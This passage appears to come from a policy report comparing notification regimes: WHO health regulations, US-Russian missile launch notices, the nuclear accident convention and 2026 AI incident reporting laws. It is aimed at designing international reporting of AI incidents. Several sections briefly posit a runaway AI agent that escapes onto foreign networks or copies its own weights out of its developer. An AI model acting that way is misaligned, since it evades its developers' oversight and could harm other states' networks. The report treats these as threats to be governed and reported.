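Under the 2005 Regulations, WHO may assess a report from any source, but must ask the state concerned to verify it before acting on it. The state has 24 hours to reply and provide the available public health information. Other countries must, as far as practicable, tell WHO within 24 hours when they find evidence of a risk abroad, such as an infected traveller. PAHO (2014), WHO's regional office for the Americas, helped produce guidance under which staff assess outside reports with the same four questions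 that states use to decide whether to notify WHO. If two of the answers are yes, staff ask the state's focal point for verification, even if the state has not notified WHO.

A government that expects news of an outbreak to leak has a further reason to notify WHO first. WHO may not make the information in a notification generally available to other countries until certain conditions are met, for example when it has declared an emergency or confirmed international spread. The same protection covers consultations, but not what WHO learns from newspapers.

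*Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations*, an early analysis of the revised text, describes the use of outside sources as weakening the motive to hide outbreaks. This fits Dye's model, in which a state hides fewer accidents when its rival is more certain that one has happened. A credible rumour can quickly make the rival much more certain.

All this depends on outsiders noticing an incident. They can notice an epidemic when hospitals fill and sick people fly abroad. An AI agent that breaks into foreign networks may also leave traces abroad, but a theft of model weights may leave none that a third country could see.

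### Whether officials reach the same decision

If Annex 2 removed discretion, officials in different countries would give the same answer about the same event. Haustein, Hollmeyer and colleagues tested this in *Should this event be notified to the World Health Organization?* (2011) by sending ten invented events, one of them close to the pneumonia above, to 193 focal points, of which 142 replied. Seven outside experts judged the same events, and an answer counted as the standard if at least five of them gave it.

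Median agreement among focal points on whether to notify was 78 percent. For six events, 76 to 91 percent chose to notify. On the other four, focal points were nearly evenly split, with majorities of 54 to 60 percent. The typical focal point chose to notify four of the five events that the experts considered notifiable, but also two of the four that the experts considered not notifiable.

The disagreements came from the wording. One event was an infection that resisted all antibiotics. Whether it was notifiable depended on whether it was "unusual", and one could call it expected because resistance has been growing for years. Another was a moderate rise in dengue fever, and Annex 2 does not specify how large a rise is serious. Even for the SARS-like pneumonia, focal points who agreed that it was serious and unusual disagreed about the risk of international spread.

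Haustein and colleagues also asked respondents for their personal opinions. For the nine events that required the questions, respondents thought WHO should hear of 62 percent and judged 66 percent notifiable under the Regulations. If they had followed their own answers to the four questions, they would have judged 71 percent notifiable. The rule thus closed about half of a gap of only nine percentage points between officials' own opinions and what it required of them. Almost two thirds of focal points departed from the two-answer test at least once. They were answering anonymously about imaginary countries, with no minister to overrule them, so the survey presumably overstates how closely states follow the test.

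In *Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases*, Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues (2012) examined whether the test identifies the right events. An investigator applied it to 175 real outbreaks and other emerging infections, using only what was known at the time. Three experts, without seeing the investigator's decisions, then judged in hindsight which events had been of international concern.

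| | Of international concern | Not of concern | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test says notify | 44 | 80 | 124 |
| Test says do not notify | 2 | 49 | 51 |
| Total | 46 | 129 | 175 |

The test caught 44 of the 46 important events, but it also gave a false alarm in 62 percent of the others. In the terms of the earlier models, the prior was 26 percent. A notification raises it only to 35 percent, so a receiver with an action threshold of 50 percent would do nothing. Silence is far more informative, since it would lower the probability to 4 percent if the state always applied the test faithfully. A trigger this broad makes sense only if a notification leads to an inquiry before any protective measures, and under the Regulations WHO stands between notification and response. Two rivals with a direct line and no such body would probably want a narrower trigger, or separate messages for "look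 into this" and "disconnect".

Most of the false alarms came from the vaguer questions. The investigator's answer matched the experts' later judgement in about half of the events for seriousness and 58 percent for unusualness, compared with 81 percent for international spread and 96 percent for travel and trade restrictions. Edelstein and colleagues would tighten the wording on seriousness and unusualness if the number of notifications grew too large. They also note that in practice officials would filter out many trivial events before applying the test.

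### The fixed list compared with the questions

Focal points should agree almost perfectly on the four listed diseases, because the duty to report them leaves no room for judgement. Haustein and colleagues included one of these in their survey, a case of wild polio, and at most 91 percent of focal points said that it was notifiable. The survey form may partly explain this, because respondents had to answer the four questions for polio too. Even so, at least 9 percent missed or doubted the duty. Ignorance is a more likely cause than concealment, since 18 percent of respondents had not used Annex 2 in the past year, and frequent users agreed with the experts more.

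Evidence from the United States better separates the effect of the list from that of the questions. *Capacity of Public Health Surveillance to Comply with Revised International Health Regulations* reports a 2009 survey answered by 47 of 51 state and similar health authorities. More than 90 percent required doctors or laboratories to report suspected cases of the four listed diseases within 24 hours. Only 25 percent said they used WHO's questions to assess other events, and 28 percent used a method of their own state. A list can be written directly into local law and followed by people who have never heard of Annex 2, while the questions require trained staff at every level. However, some states probably required reports of smallpox and polio long before 2005, so the list probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

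The questions still add a great deal, because they catch events that a list alone would miss, as the old list missed SARS. *Assessment of Public Health Events through International Health Regulations, United States, 2007–2011* counts 24 American events that reached WHO's secure website by December 2011. Twelve involved influenza. The others included salmonella outbreaks, contaminated heparin (a blood thinner) and an oil spill, none of which is on any list of diseases.

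*A survey of International Health Regulations National Focal Points experiences* found that 76 percent of focal points that had ever notified WHO based the decision mostly or completely on Annex 2. Only 5 percent said they had ever decided against notifying a potential emergency, and one of these gave as a reason "maybe fear of its impact". That figure may be too low, because officials have a motive to understate such decisions, and someone who answered "no" to three of the Annex 2 questions would not regard the event as a potential emergency. Haustein and colleagues quote a WHO audit from the early years of the regulations, which found that focal points "are not yet a major source of early information to WHO on events". They attribute this to weak surveillance, poor communication inside countries and politics, since their own survey suggested that officials could use the Annex 2 test well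 enough.

### Punishing the state that reports

A government that reports an outbreak may lose tourists and export markets within days. The Regulations try to prevent this, and WHO recommends against needless restrictions, but its recommendations are not binding. Worsnop (2017), in *Provoking Barriers*, found that close to a quarter of states imposed trade or travel barriers against WHO's recommendations in both the 2009 influenza pandemic and the 2014 Ebola outbreak. Worsnop argues that WHO's declaration of an emergency can itself provoke such barriers, because it draws attention to the danger without doing more to deter states from imposing them. Worsnop, Grépin and colleagues (2022), in *The Unintended Consequences of Information Provision*, extend the argument to border closures during the COVID-19 pandemic. They argue that the information the system produces sets off the reactions the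 system was meant to restrain, and that the problem is not that states signed the Regulations insincerely.

It is harder to establish whether this makes governments conceal outbreaks, because poor countries also report late when they are unable to report sooner. *Concealing Disease* tests the two explanations against each other using data on the timeliness of reports from 1996 to 2014. The data indicate that unwillingness as well as inability delayed reports, and the paper concludes that better laboratories alone may not solve the problem. The evidence is indirect, since researchers can observe the delay but not the motive.

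*Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* covers a longer period, following reports of meningitis to WHO from 54 African countries between 1966 and 2002. After an outbreak linked to the pilgrimage to Mecca in 1987, pilgrims faced stricter vaccination requirements, and reporting declined. Once a report could bring vaccines, reporting recovered among countries that had not been reporting. The data predate the present Regulations, and other things also changed during the period, but the pattern fits the calculation in the first section, where a state that loses 20 by reporting hides its accident.

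The Regulations require states to report outbreaks but leave other states free to punish them for reporting. Two rival states could address this by agreeing on what the receiver may do with a notification, and they could offer the reporting state a benefit in return, such as technical help.

The survey of field epidemiologists showed that local officials have their own reasons to stay quiet, and the Regulations do not apply to them directly. *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region* also lists practical obstacles below the national level, such as too few staff, missing diagnostic equipment and a lack of time. A national government that is willing to report outbreaks may therefore not learn of them.

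### Faster discovery, and who deserves the credit

Kluberg, Mekaru and colleagues (2016), in *Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014*, measured delays in 347 outbreaks that WHO had published in its outbreak news. The median outbreak took 20 days to be discovered and 32 days to become public. After the new Regulations took effect in June 2007, the daily chance of discovering an outbreak was 84 percent higher than before. The daily chance of an outbreak becoming public rose by only 18 percent, and that increase was not statistically significant.

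These results don't favour the rule as an explanation. When Kluberg and colleagues repeated the comparison with other dividing years, the largest difference came from using 2005, two years before the Regulations took effect. WHO's members adopted the text that year, so some governments may have prepared early. But 2005 also followed SARS, which frightened many governments into improving their surveillance, and internet access was spreading quickly at the time. The rule should have most directly affected the step from learning of an outbreak to reporting it, where the data show the least improvement.

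In the least democratic quarter of countries in the sample, outbreaks were discovered after a median of 10 days and made public after 32.5. In the most democratic quarter, they were discovered after 17 days and made public after 23. Kluberg and colleagues did not consider the differences between political systems noteworthy, and the margins of error are wide. Still, the three-week gap between discovery and publication in the least democratic quarter seems more likely to reflect reluctance to disclose than a shortage of laboratories.

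In *Timeliness of Nongovernmental versus Governmental Global Outbreak Communications*, outbreaks first reported by nongovernmental sources became public about 10 days earlier on average than those that governments announced, but the sample was too small for the difference to be statistically significant. Governments shortened their delay by about 6 percent a year between 1996 and 2009. That improvement began a decade before the rule, and it is what one would expect if officials knew that others would soon publish the news. *Internet and Free Press Are Associated with Reduced Lags* is consistent with this explanation, though countries with a free press differ from others in many respects.

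Better detection by outsiders therefore probably explains more of the faster reporting than the duty to notify does. The two effects are hard to separate, because the Regulations also gave outsiders' reports an official use. A newspaper story about a mystery illness now leads to a question that the government must answer within a day. However, extreme delays did become rarer after the Regulations took effect in 2007. Delays in discovery of more than 102 days fell from an average of 2.5 a year to none, and extreme delays in publication fell from 2.4 a year to 0.75.

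These studies cannot count unreported outbreaks, and none measures whether states met the 24-hour deadline. Kluberg and colleagues count an outbreak as public once anyone has published the news, so their figure would be the same whether a government had notified WHO in confidence weeks earlier or never notified it at all.

### The amendments and the American withdrawal

WHO's members amended the Regulations in June 2024, after the COVID-19 pandemic, and the changes took effect on 19 September 2025. The amendments did not change the list of four diseases or the two-answer test. Annex 2 now expressly requires clusters of severe respiratory disease of unknown or novel cause to go through the four questions, which covers the hospital in the example above. A state that lacks the information to answer them "should" now consult WHO, where the earlier text used "may". Likewise, WHO "should" rather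 than "may" share what it knows with other countries if a state refuses an offer of collaboration and the risk is large enough. The amendments also require each state to name a national authority to coordinate the Regulations at home, and add a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency".

According to WHO, the amended text applies to 182 of the 196 parties. The other 14 may not all have rejected it. Four states had rejected an earlier set of amendments in 2022, and for them the new text was to take effect only in September 2026, unless they rejected it by March. A state that rejects an amendment remains bound by the older text, including the duty to notify.

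The United States rejected the amendments on 18 July 2025, one day before the deadline. The US health department's statement, *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (HHS, 2025), says that the amendments would let WHO order lockdowns and travel restrictions. Their text does not support this, because it defines WHO's recommendations as "non-binding advice". The objection shows that a reporting rule can fail for reasons unrelated to reporting when governments put it in the same document as emergency powers and the sharing of medicines.

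On 22 January 2026 the United States completed its withdrawal from WHO. CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026) cites WHO's handling of the pandemic "that arose out of Wuhan" as one reason. The United States thus left the body that passes on outbreak warnings partly because it felt poorly warned, while China, which it blamed, remained a member. How much of the US duty to notify remains is unclear. A country outside WHO can accept the Regulations voluntarily and can leave them on six months' notice, and the US health department wrote in 2025 that the amendments would bind the United States regardless of the withdrawal unless it rejected them. WHO (2026) responded that the withdrawal raised issues for its Executive Board to consider.

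The United States stopped funding the World Health Organization and withdrew its staff. It also leaves the global network that shares influenza data and samples for each year's vaccines, according to the Infectious Diseases Society of America, cited in CIDRAP's *US formally withdraws from World Health Organization, leaving debt*. Influenza accounted for half of the events the United States reported in the first years of the Regulations.

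American officials plan to replace WHO with data-sharing agreements between the United States and individual countries, but have not said how many they have. Gostin, an expert on health treaties whom Fortune (2026) interviewed, doubts that more than a couple of dozen countries will sign. He also questioned whether China, where many new viruses first appear, would sign one. Under the Regulations, the United States could expect to hear of those viruses without negotiating with China.

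## Nuclear accidents and missile launches: how rival states have kept notification rules

Under the disease rules, WHO is the intermediary between the government that reports a danger and the governments that react to it. The United States and Russia have instead notified each other directly before launching long-range missiles since 1988, and they continued through the end of the Soviet Union, the war in Ukraine and the expiry of their last arms treaty. Russia also belongs to a 1986 convention on reporting nuclear accidents, which it appears to have evaded at least once. Because the same government has treated the two notification rules so differently, the rules and the events they cover probably explain the difference.

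### The duty to report a nuclear accident

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded early on 26 April 1986. Other governments found out two days later, when radiation alarms went off at a power station in Sweden. Swedish officials asked the Soviet government for an explanation, and it confirmed an accident that evening.

Five months after the Chernobyl explosion, governments meeting in Vienna adopted the convention reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986). It applies when an accident at certain kinds of facility releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the release may cross a border in a way "that could be of radiological safety significance for another State". The responsible state must then notify the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the countries that may be affected. It must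 report the nature, time and place of the accident, and then provide information that would help those countries protect themselves.

The convention requires states to give notice "forthwith" but sets no deadline in hours, and it doesn't specify the level of radiation at which a release becomes significant. The responsible state decides that for its own accident, as it does with the four questions in the disease rules. Disputes can go to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but a state may opt out of both when it joins, and several nuclear powers did.

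The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident covers only some military accidents. Its list of facilities includes any reactor, wherever it is, so a submarine's reactor counts, but it does not include nuclear weapons. Under a separate article, states "may" report other nuclear accidents, and the five recognised nuclear powers declared in 1986 that they would do so voluntarily. Warning of an accident with a warhead is therefore discretionary, even between states that have signed the convention.

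Very few accidents since 1986 have come near the threshold for notification. The largest, at Fukushima in Japan in 2011, was shown on live television, so it provides little evidence about whether a government would report an accident that nobody else had noticed.

A better test came in autumn 2017, when monitoring stations across Europe picked up ruthenium-106, a radioactive substance that forms in nuclear fuel. France's radiation safety institute used weather data to place the source between the Volga and the Urals, a region that contains Mayak, a Russian plant that reprocesses spent fuel. The IAEA asked governments in the region whether they had had an accident, and none said yes. Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, denied that its plants were responsible.

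The responsible state may not have broken the convention. The amounts that reached other European countries were too small to endanger people there, so it could have decided that the release had no "radiological safety significance" abroad. A notification rule triggered by harm to other states allows the same argument after any accident whose effects turn out to be mild.

The cloud also shows a weakness in the unravelling argument, which assumes that the receiver knows who is withholding information. Europeans were sure that an accident had happened somewhere, but the guilty state's denial looked the same as an innocent state's, and only the weather calculations distinguished them. A runaway AI agent on foreign servers could pose the same problem if nothing in its code shows who built it.

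### A day's notice before a launch

American and Russian satellites and radars detect a large missile launch within minutes, but they can't detect its purpose, so one side could mistake the other's test for an attack.

The United States and the Soviet Union had promised since 1971 to announce missile launches that would leave their own territory in the other's direction. *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026) describes several attempts to widen that duty. One was part of a 1979 arms treaty that never entered into force. In 1982 Ronald Reagan proposed notice of all long-range tests, but the Soviet side refused for years to discuss such measures apart from a full arms treaty. According to the Reagan Library (1988), Soviet negotiators finally accepted the idea on a Sunday and handed over a draft very similar to the American one, and both governments signed that Tuesday.

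The agreement has six short articles. Each side must notify the other at least 24 hours before every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, giving the planned date, the launch area and the area where the warheads will land. A notice stays valid for four days, so a delay within that time needs no new message. The agreement has no end date, and a party must give twelve months' notice before leaving.

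A missile launch notice is close to verifiable information, because the receiver can check its prediction. If state A announces a flight from California to an atoll in the Pacific, state B's radars will show within minutes whether the missile is going there. State A could hardly pass off an attack on state B's capital as the announced test.

The rule also affects how B should interpret an unannounced launch. Suppose B detects 1,001 launches over a very long period, 1,000 of them tests and one an attack. Without notices, the chance that any given launch is the attack is about 0.1 percent. If A announces 99 percent of its tests, ten tests arrive unannounced, and the chance that an unannounced launch is the attack rises to 1 in 11, or 9 percent. If A announces 99.9 percent, the chance is 50 percent. These numbers are invented, but in general, the more reliably A announces its tests, the more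 alarming a test becomes when its notice gets lost.

In 1995, under a different procedure, Norwegian scientists told Russia's foreign ministry that they were about to launch a research rocket. Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023) write in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* that the notice never reached the defence ministry, for reasons still unknown. Russian radar crews saw the rocket, President Yeltsin put the strategic forces on high alert, and for several minutes he and his commanders considered whether to activate the briefcases that control nuclear weapons.

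### The offices that carry the messages

The 1988 notices go through nuclear risk reduction centres rather than ordinary foreign ministry channels. The two governments had agreed in 1987 to set up these centres, one in the US State Department and one in the Soviet defence ministry, with a permanent link between them. The American senators who first proposed such centres also wanted them to manage crises and discuss nuclear doctrine. The governments limited them to transmitting messages, which probably made it easier to keep them open when relations were poor.

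The centres exchanged 1,800 messages in their first year, about five a day. By the tenth anniversary, the American centre had sent and received 15,000 under nearly 20 agreements. New START, the 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, later added more than 25,000. Staff also test the line every two hours, so the centres stay in contact even when there is nothing to report.

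Gottemoeller and Zhukov think an office like this has to answer messages and pass them to the right agencies quickly. They think it fair to assume that the Norwegian notice would have arrived if it had gone through the Russian centre. That is plausible, since the centre belongs to the ministry that never got the message. But they acknowledge that there is little evidence of the centres' effect on the risk of war, and Gottemoeller, a former senior American arms control official, is not neutral.

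Their best example is a discretionary warning. On 11 September 2001 the United States raised the alert level of its forces, and the attack on the Pentagon had cut the usual military line to Moscow. A senior American official used the centre to tell the Russian defence ministry about the higher alert, adding, "This is not directed at Russia". The message was cheap talk, but it was easy to believe because the whole world could see why the Americans were on alert. The rule had provided a working line that was staffed at both ends.

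In 2013 the United States and Russia also began using the centres to notify each other of cyber incidents. The American centre gives its findings on who was behind an attack to members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, a security body to which both countries belong. It first did so in 2020, over SolarWinds, a break-in through widely used network software that Washington blamed on Russia. That notice is the nearest precedent for one about an AI agent loose on foreign networks, but it came from the victim rather than the state that knew the most.

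### Launch notices after the treaty collapsed

The staged breakdown of New START shows which reporting duties a government keeps when it gives up most of them. Russia suspended the treaty in February 2023. In late March, Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said that all information exchanges under it had stopped, including warnings of missile tests. ClickOrlando's *Russia to keep missile test notices under Cold War era deal* (2023) reports that he corrected himself a day later and said Russia would still give notice under the 1988 agreement.

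Within two weeks, Russia fired an intercontinental missile at a range in Kazakhstan. Ryabkov said notice had gone to Washington "as usual", according to Interfax's *Russia notifies U.S. about ICBM test launch*. In June the United States stopped sending its own New START data on where its missiles and bombers were, but both sides again kept the launch notices, TASS reported in *Russia, US to retain notifications on ICBM, SLBM launches under 1988 treaty* (2023).

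Until March 2023, the American centre received more than 1,000 messages a year from Russia, nearly all under New START. American officials then expected the yearly total to fall below a tenth of its 2019 level, according to Hammer (2023), in *Inside the Little-Known U.S. Arms Control Center in Daily Contact With Russia*. Russia now sent only occasional launch notices, though its staff kept answering routine checks of the line.

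New START expired on 5 February 2026, and Washington had not replied to Russia's offer to keep observing its limits (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). The 1988 launch notification agreement does not depend on the treaty. A month after the treaty expired, the United States tested a Minuteman III intercontinental missile, and Ryabkov said that the agreement was working (B92, 2026, *Moscow admits*). In May he announced that Russia had suspended its dialogue with Washington on nuclear arms control (Aris, 2026, *Moscow has closed the Ukraine ceasefire dialogue with the US*). But the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), updated in November, lists launch notices among the measures to which Russian officials still say they are committed.

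Most of this comes from Russian officials, and neither government publishes the notices. Because neither side has accused the other of a violation, Alberque and colleagues infer that both have complied since February 2026. The lack of accusations would be weak evidence for most rules, but it is fairly strong for this one because each side can see the other's launches and would know at once if a notice were missing. Ryabkov's statement about the Minuteman is also stronger evidence than his statements about Russian launches, because in that case Russia was receiving the notice.

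Legal form does not explain why Russia dropped one disclosure rule in 2023 and kept another. New START and the 1988 agreement were both legally binding, the same two centres handled the messages, and the same dispute affected both. Russia stopped sending New START data but kept sending launch notices under the 1988 agreement. The data gave Washington information about forces it could not fully observe, and withholding it did Russia little harm in the short run. An unannounced launch, by contrast, could have led American commanders to think that they were under attack.

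Russia has given notice where the agreement may not have required it. In November 2024 it warned the United States before firing a new missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. Moscow describes the missile as medium-range, which would put it outside the 1988 agreement. The Kremlin said it sent the notice half an hour before the launch. That was enough to keep Washington from misreading the launch, without giving Ukraine the time to prepare that a full day's notice would have.

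### Promises that went further

Russia and the United States have also tried more ambitious exchanges, with less success. Under the Hague Code of Conduct, which 145 states have voluntarily joined, governments notify the other members of ballistic missile and space rocket launches. Russia began sending these notices in 2004 and suspended them in 2008, complaining among other things that the United States was not complying. The United States had been waiting for a separate deal with Russia and did not start sending notices until 2010.

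For long-range tests, the code asks for much the same information as the 1988 agreement, which Russia never suspended. The code is not legally binding, but the more important difference is probably that the United States was not sending notices under it. Under the 1988 agreement, each Russian notice helps protect Russia from having a test mistaken for an attack, and Russia gets American notices in exchange. Under the code, Russia was giving information to a large group of governments, most of which had no missile launches to announce.

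In June 2000 the American and Russian presidents agreed to set up a joint centre in Moscow, where 16 Americans and 19 Russians would share what their early-warning systems detected. The centre never opened because talks stalled over American missile defence, funding, liability and tax, and the governments gave up after Russia violated another arms treaty. Alberque and colleagues conclude that modest, clearly defined agreements between two states have been durable, while broad and intrusive ones often fail because the parties lack shared security interests.

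That conclusion fits the record but rests on few cases. It may also partly reflect timing, since governments tend to sign ambitious agreements in friendly periods that do not last.

### India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan have fought several wars since 1947, and missiles from either can reach the other in minutes. In October 2005 they agreed to notify each other before testing ballistic missiles. Each must give notice through foreign ministries and embassies at least 72 hours before the start of a five-day launch window. The agreement also bars test missiles from crossing the border or the line that divides Kashmir, flying within 40 kilometres of either, or landing within 75 kilometres.

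The rule does not cover cruise missiles, which fly under power at low altitude, or ballistic missiles that a submarine fires underwater. It also allows several launches within one window, so a real attack could in theory follow an announced test. Senior officials in both capitals told Alberque and colleagues that the other side had failed to announce some launches. The agreement has nonetheless survived repeated crises, and the Congressional Research Service still counted it among the measures in place in November 2026. The two countries have a better record with an older pledge not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, under which they have exchanged lists of those facilities every year since 1992.

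On 9 March 2022 India accidentally launched a BrahMos cruise missile, which flew more than 100 kilometres into Pakistan and crashed. The 2005 agreement did not require a notice, because it covers only planned tests of ballistic missiles. A 2007 agreement covers accidents involving nuclear weapons, and this missile was unarmed. India could therefore decide whether to warn Pakistan. Its senior officers had a hotline to their Pakistani counterparts, but Alberque and colleagues write that India did not use it.

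Pakistan learned of the missile from its own air defences and made the incident public the next day. India acknowledged the accident about 48 hours after the launch and blamed a technical fault. Like the company managers who publish reassuring facts once bad news is out, India spoke when it had little left to hide, and by then its account was harder to believe. Some Pakistani leaders still say the launch was a deliberate provocation or a test.

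A prompt call might have persuaded more of them, but the missile was in the air for only a few minutes. To keep Pakistan from responding wrongly in that time, an officer at or near the launch site would have needed standing permission to make the call. The 72-hour deadline in the 2005 agreement would not work for accidents because it counts back from a planned launch, and a deadline for an accident can start only when somebody notices it.

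### Sensors in place of messages

States can also try to take the decision to disclose away from officials. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests has not entered into force, but its organisation in Vienna already runs a worldwide monitoring network designed to have more than 300 stations. The stations detect vibrations in the ground, the oceans and the air, and some also sample the air for radioactive particles. Member states can see the data sent to Vienna, so a government with a station on its territory can share evidence of a test without admitting to one, as long as it keeps the station running.

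On 8 August 2019 an explosion at a Russian naval test site near Nyonoksa, on the White Sea, killed at least five people and briefly raised radiation levels in a nearby city. American officials later said it happened while Russia was recovering a nuclear-powered missile from the sea. Stations in the nuclear test-ban treaty organisation's monitoring network registered the blast. Two days later, two Russian stations that sample the air for radioactivity stopped sending data, and two more followed within days. Russia told the organisation that there were communication problems, while its deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said that handing over the data was voluntary. Stations later resumed sending data.

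The gap was informative because anyone can see an interruption in a constant stream. Suppose B thinks there is a 20 percent chance that an explosion released something A wants to hide. Suppose also that the nearest stations go silent half the time after such a release, and 1 percent of the time otherwise, because of ordinary faults. If they go silent, B's estimate rises to (0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.01), or about 93 percent. B learns much less from a missing accident report, since in most months there is nothing to report.

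But other states could infer from the silence only that Russia probably had a secret. The particles might have shown what kind of device had exploded, but other states could not get that data from the stations while they were off. The ruthenium cloud was harder to hide because many of the stations that detected it were outside Russia, where Moscow could not switch them off.

Other continuous exchanges have ended. A 1991 arms treaty required both sides to share the measurements their missiles transmitted during test flights and set rules against obscuring them. That provision lapsed in December 2009. NATO and Russia began pooling radar data on aircraft in 2011 to help deal with hijackings, and they ended the project after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. Automatic data sharing thus replaces many separate decisions to report with a single decision to leave the system on, which a government can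 reverse when relations turn bad or the data become embarrassing.

### Whether the notices needed an agreement

The table sorts four cases by whether the sender planned the event and how well the rival could see it.

| | The rival can see the event | The rival cannot easily see it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planned | US and Russian missile launches: no reported break in notices since 1988 | New START data on nuclear forces: Russia stopped sending them in 2023 |
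| Accident | Indian missile in Pakistan: India acknowledged it after two days | Source of the ruthenium cloud: no state has acknowledged it |

The pattern matches the theory, but with one case in each cell it is only suggestive. A sender has little reason to hide what its rival will see, and a planned test is not embarrassing. In the earlier example, A lost 20 by reporting an accident and nothing by hiding it. Reporting a missile launch does the sender almost no harm, while staying silent could start a war.

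Frequent events also let the receiver measure how reliable the sender is. If B has seen 100 of A's launches and received notice of every one, it can be 95 percent confident that A skips notice for fewer than about 3 in 100. If A has had one accident and reported it, B can be equally confident only that A hides fewer than 95 in 100. B also cannot infer from a long launch record that A will report accidents, because A has different reasons to hide them.

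Perhaps the 1988 launch agreement constrains neither government, and both would give notice without it. The Oreshnik notice is evidence of such a habit, because by Moscow's own description the agreement does not cover that missile. A March 2023 TASS report that Russia would continue the launch notices "on a voluntary basis" is weaker evidence. In the sentence TASS quoted from Ryabkov, those words come before a promise to respect New START's limits on weapons, and he then adds that Russia will "continue to abide by" the 1988 agreement.

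China agreed in 2009 to exchange launch notices with Russia, but it has refused a similar agreement with the United States, citing operational security and the risk of intelligence gathering. In 2024 it told Washington in advance about a test over the Pacific. On 6 July 2026 it tested a submarine-launched missile, reportedly with little notice. Five weeks later, in the *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (Finnish Foreign Ministry, 2026), 41 governments called on all states to announce such launches at least 24 hours ahead and complained that recent tests in the Pacific had not followed the usual practice. Russia called the appeal legally baseless, but according to Life.ru's *МИД России назвал несостоятельным призыв США уведомлять о пусках ракет* (2026), it did not consider itself the target because it already exchanges launch data with Washington.

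A government with no agreement may warn its rival one year and barely do so two years later, while Washington and Moscow have kept up their notices under their agreements even when relations were very bad. That difference probably overstates the effect of an agreement, because whatever makes China unwilling to sign one may also make it unwilling to give notice.

The 1988 agreement most clearly added a reliable procedure. It specifies what the message contains, when it must arrive and which office receives it, and the centres have somebody on duty to read it. By contrast, the Norwegian scientists in 1995 gave their usual notice, and it got lost inside the Russian government. Both governments had a motive to prevent mistakes before 1988, but they had promised notice of only some launches.

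States have the worst record of reporting accidents that their rivals may not see, and a runaway AI agent would be one of these. Two states could start instead by announcing planned events, such as a test in which state A lets AI agents operate on the open internet. State B might notice the traffic and mistake it for an attack, so A would have a reason to announce the test, as it does with a missile launch. These notices would not oblige A to report an accident, but they would keep duty officers on both sides in regular contact, which would give A a channel for warning B about one.

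## Whether reporting triggers catch AI incidents

Before state A can notify state B of an AI accident, A's government must learn of it. The company that built the system usually knows first, so a rule between states depends on a working domestic reporting rule. Several governments now require companies to report such accidents, and in 2026 researchers tested a set of international reporting triggers on ten real incidents.

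### Reporting laws in December 2026

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | In force |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of fundamental-rights law, serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | Authority of the member state where it happened, then the European Commission | August 2026, but see below |
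| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents; a voluntary code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | The Commission's AI Office | Yes |
| California, SB 53 | Four "critical safety incidents", three of which require actual harm | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | State Office of Emergency Services; a public safety body in the 24-hour case | January 2026 |
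| New York, RAISE Act | Similar to California's | 72 hours | An office in the state's financial regulator | Due January 2027 |
| China, general cybersecurity rules | Network incidents above a set grade of damage | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 4 hours for most other operators | Sector regulators and police, or the provincial internet regulator | November 2025 |

The EU's duty to report serious incidents with high-risk AI systems began on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, but for now it covers no systems. An amending regulation of 8 July 2026, which Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks up against the old text, postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. The official version on EUR-Lex delays those rules until December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, but does not move the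 reporting duty. When negotiators reached the deal, the law firm Pinsent Masons listed incident reporting among the postponed duties, which has the same practical effect.

The timing of the duty for general-purpose models did not change. The trade site ComplexDiscovery noted that the AI Office would still take on its full enforcement role in August 2026. Meta declined to sign the code of practice. Companies that signed it report on a form that the Commission published in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. The code's most useful provision for a runaway agent is the five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, which include a model copying its own weights out of the company.

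Outside the EU, none of these laws requires a government to tell a foreign one about an incident. Within the EU, a national authority must immediately tell the Commission about a serious incident, even if the authority has taken no action. Under the July amendments, reports about high-risk systems that a company has built on its own general-purpose model go directly to the AI Office, which passes the information to the country where the company or its legal representative is based. If that country is Ireland and the harm occurred in Portugal, the amendments add no duty to tell Portugal.

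The EU Act applies to developers outside the EU that sell there, so an American company may have to tell Brussels about an incident before its own federal government hears of it. The Chinese rules instead apply to whoever operates the affected network in China, so a Chinese developer whose agent broke into a hospital abroad might have nothing to report under them.

A rival government could not easily count the reports. The EU treats them as confidential, and California exempts them from its public records law, although the state will publish anonymized totals each year from 2027.

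The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August. Fewer than 30 percent of them, or seven at most, had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The report, whose writing group was based mainly at Chinese institutions, also found clear gaps in the exchange of risk information across borders. It defines an AI incident as one with consequences such as injury, disruption or loss, so an agent that had escaped but not yet done any damage would not count.

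### Eight questions for an international trigger

These laws set out when a company must report an incident to its regulator. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, asked when an incident should also involve other countries. They reviewed the European and Californian rules and those of older fields such as health, finance and aviation. They narrowed 27 candidate considerations to eight criteria, which an official applies in order.

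| Question | What follows |
| --- | --- |
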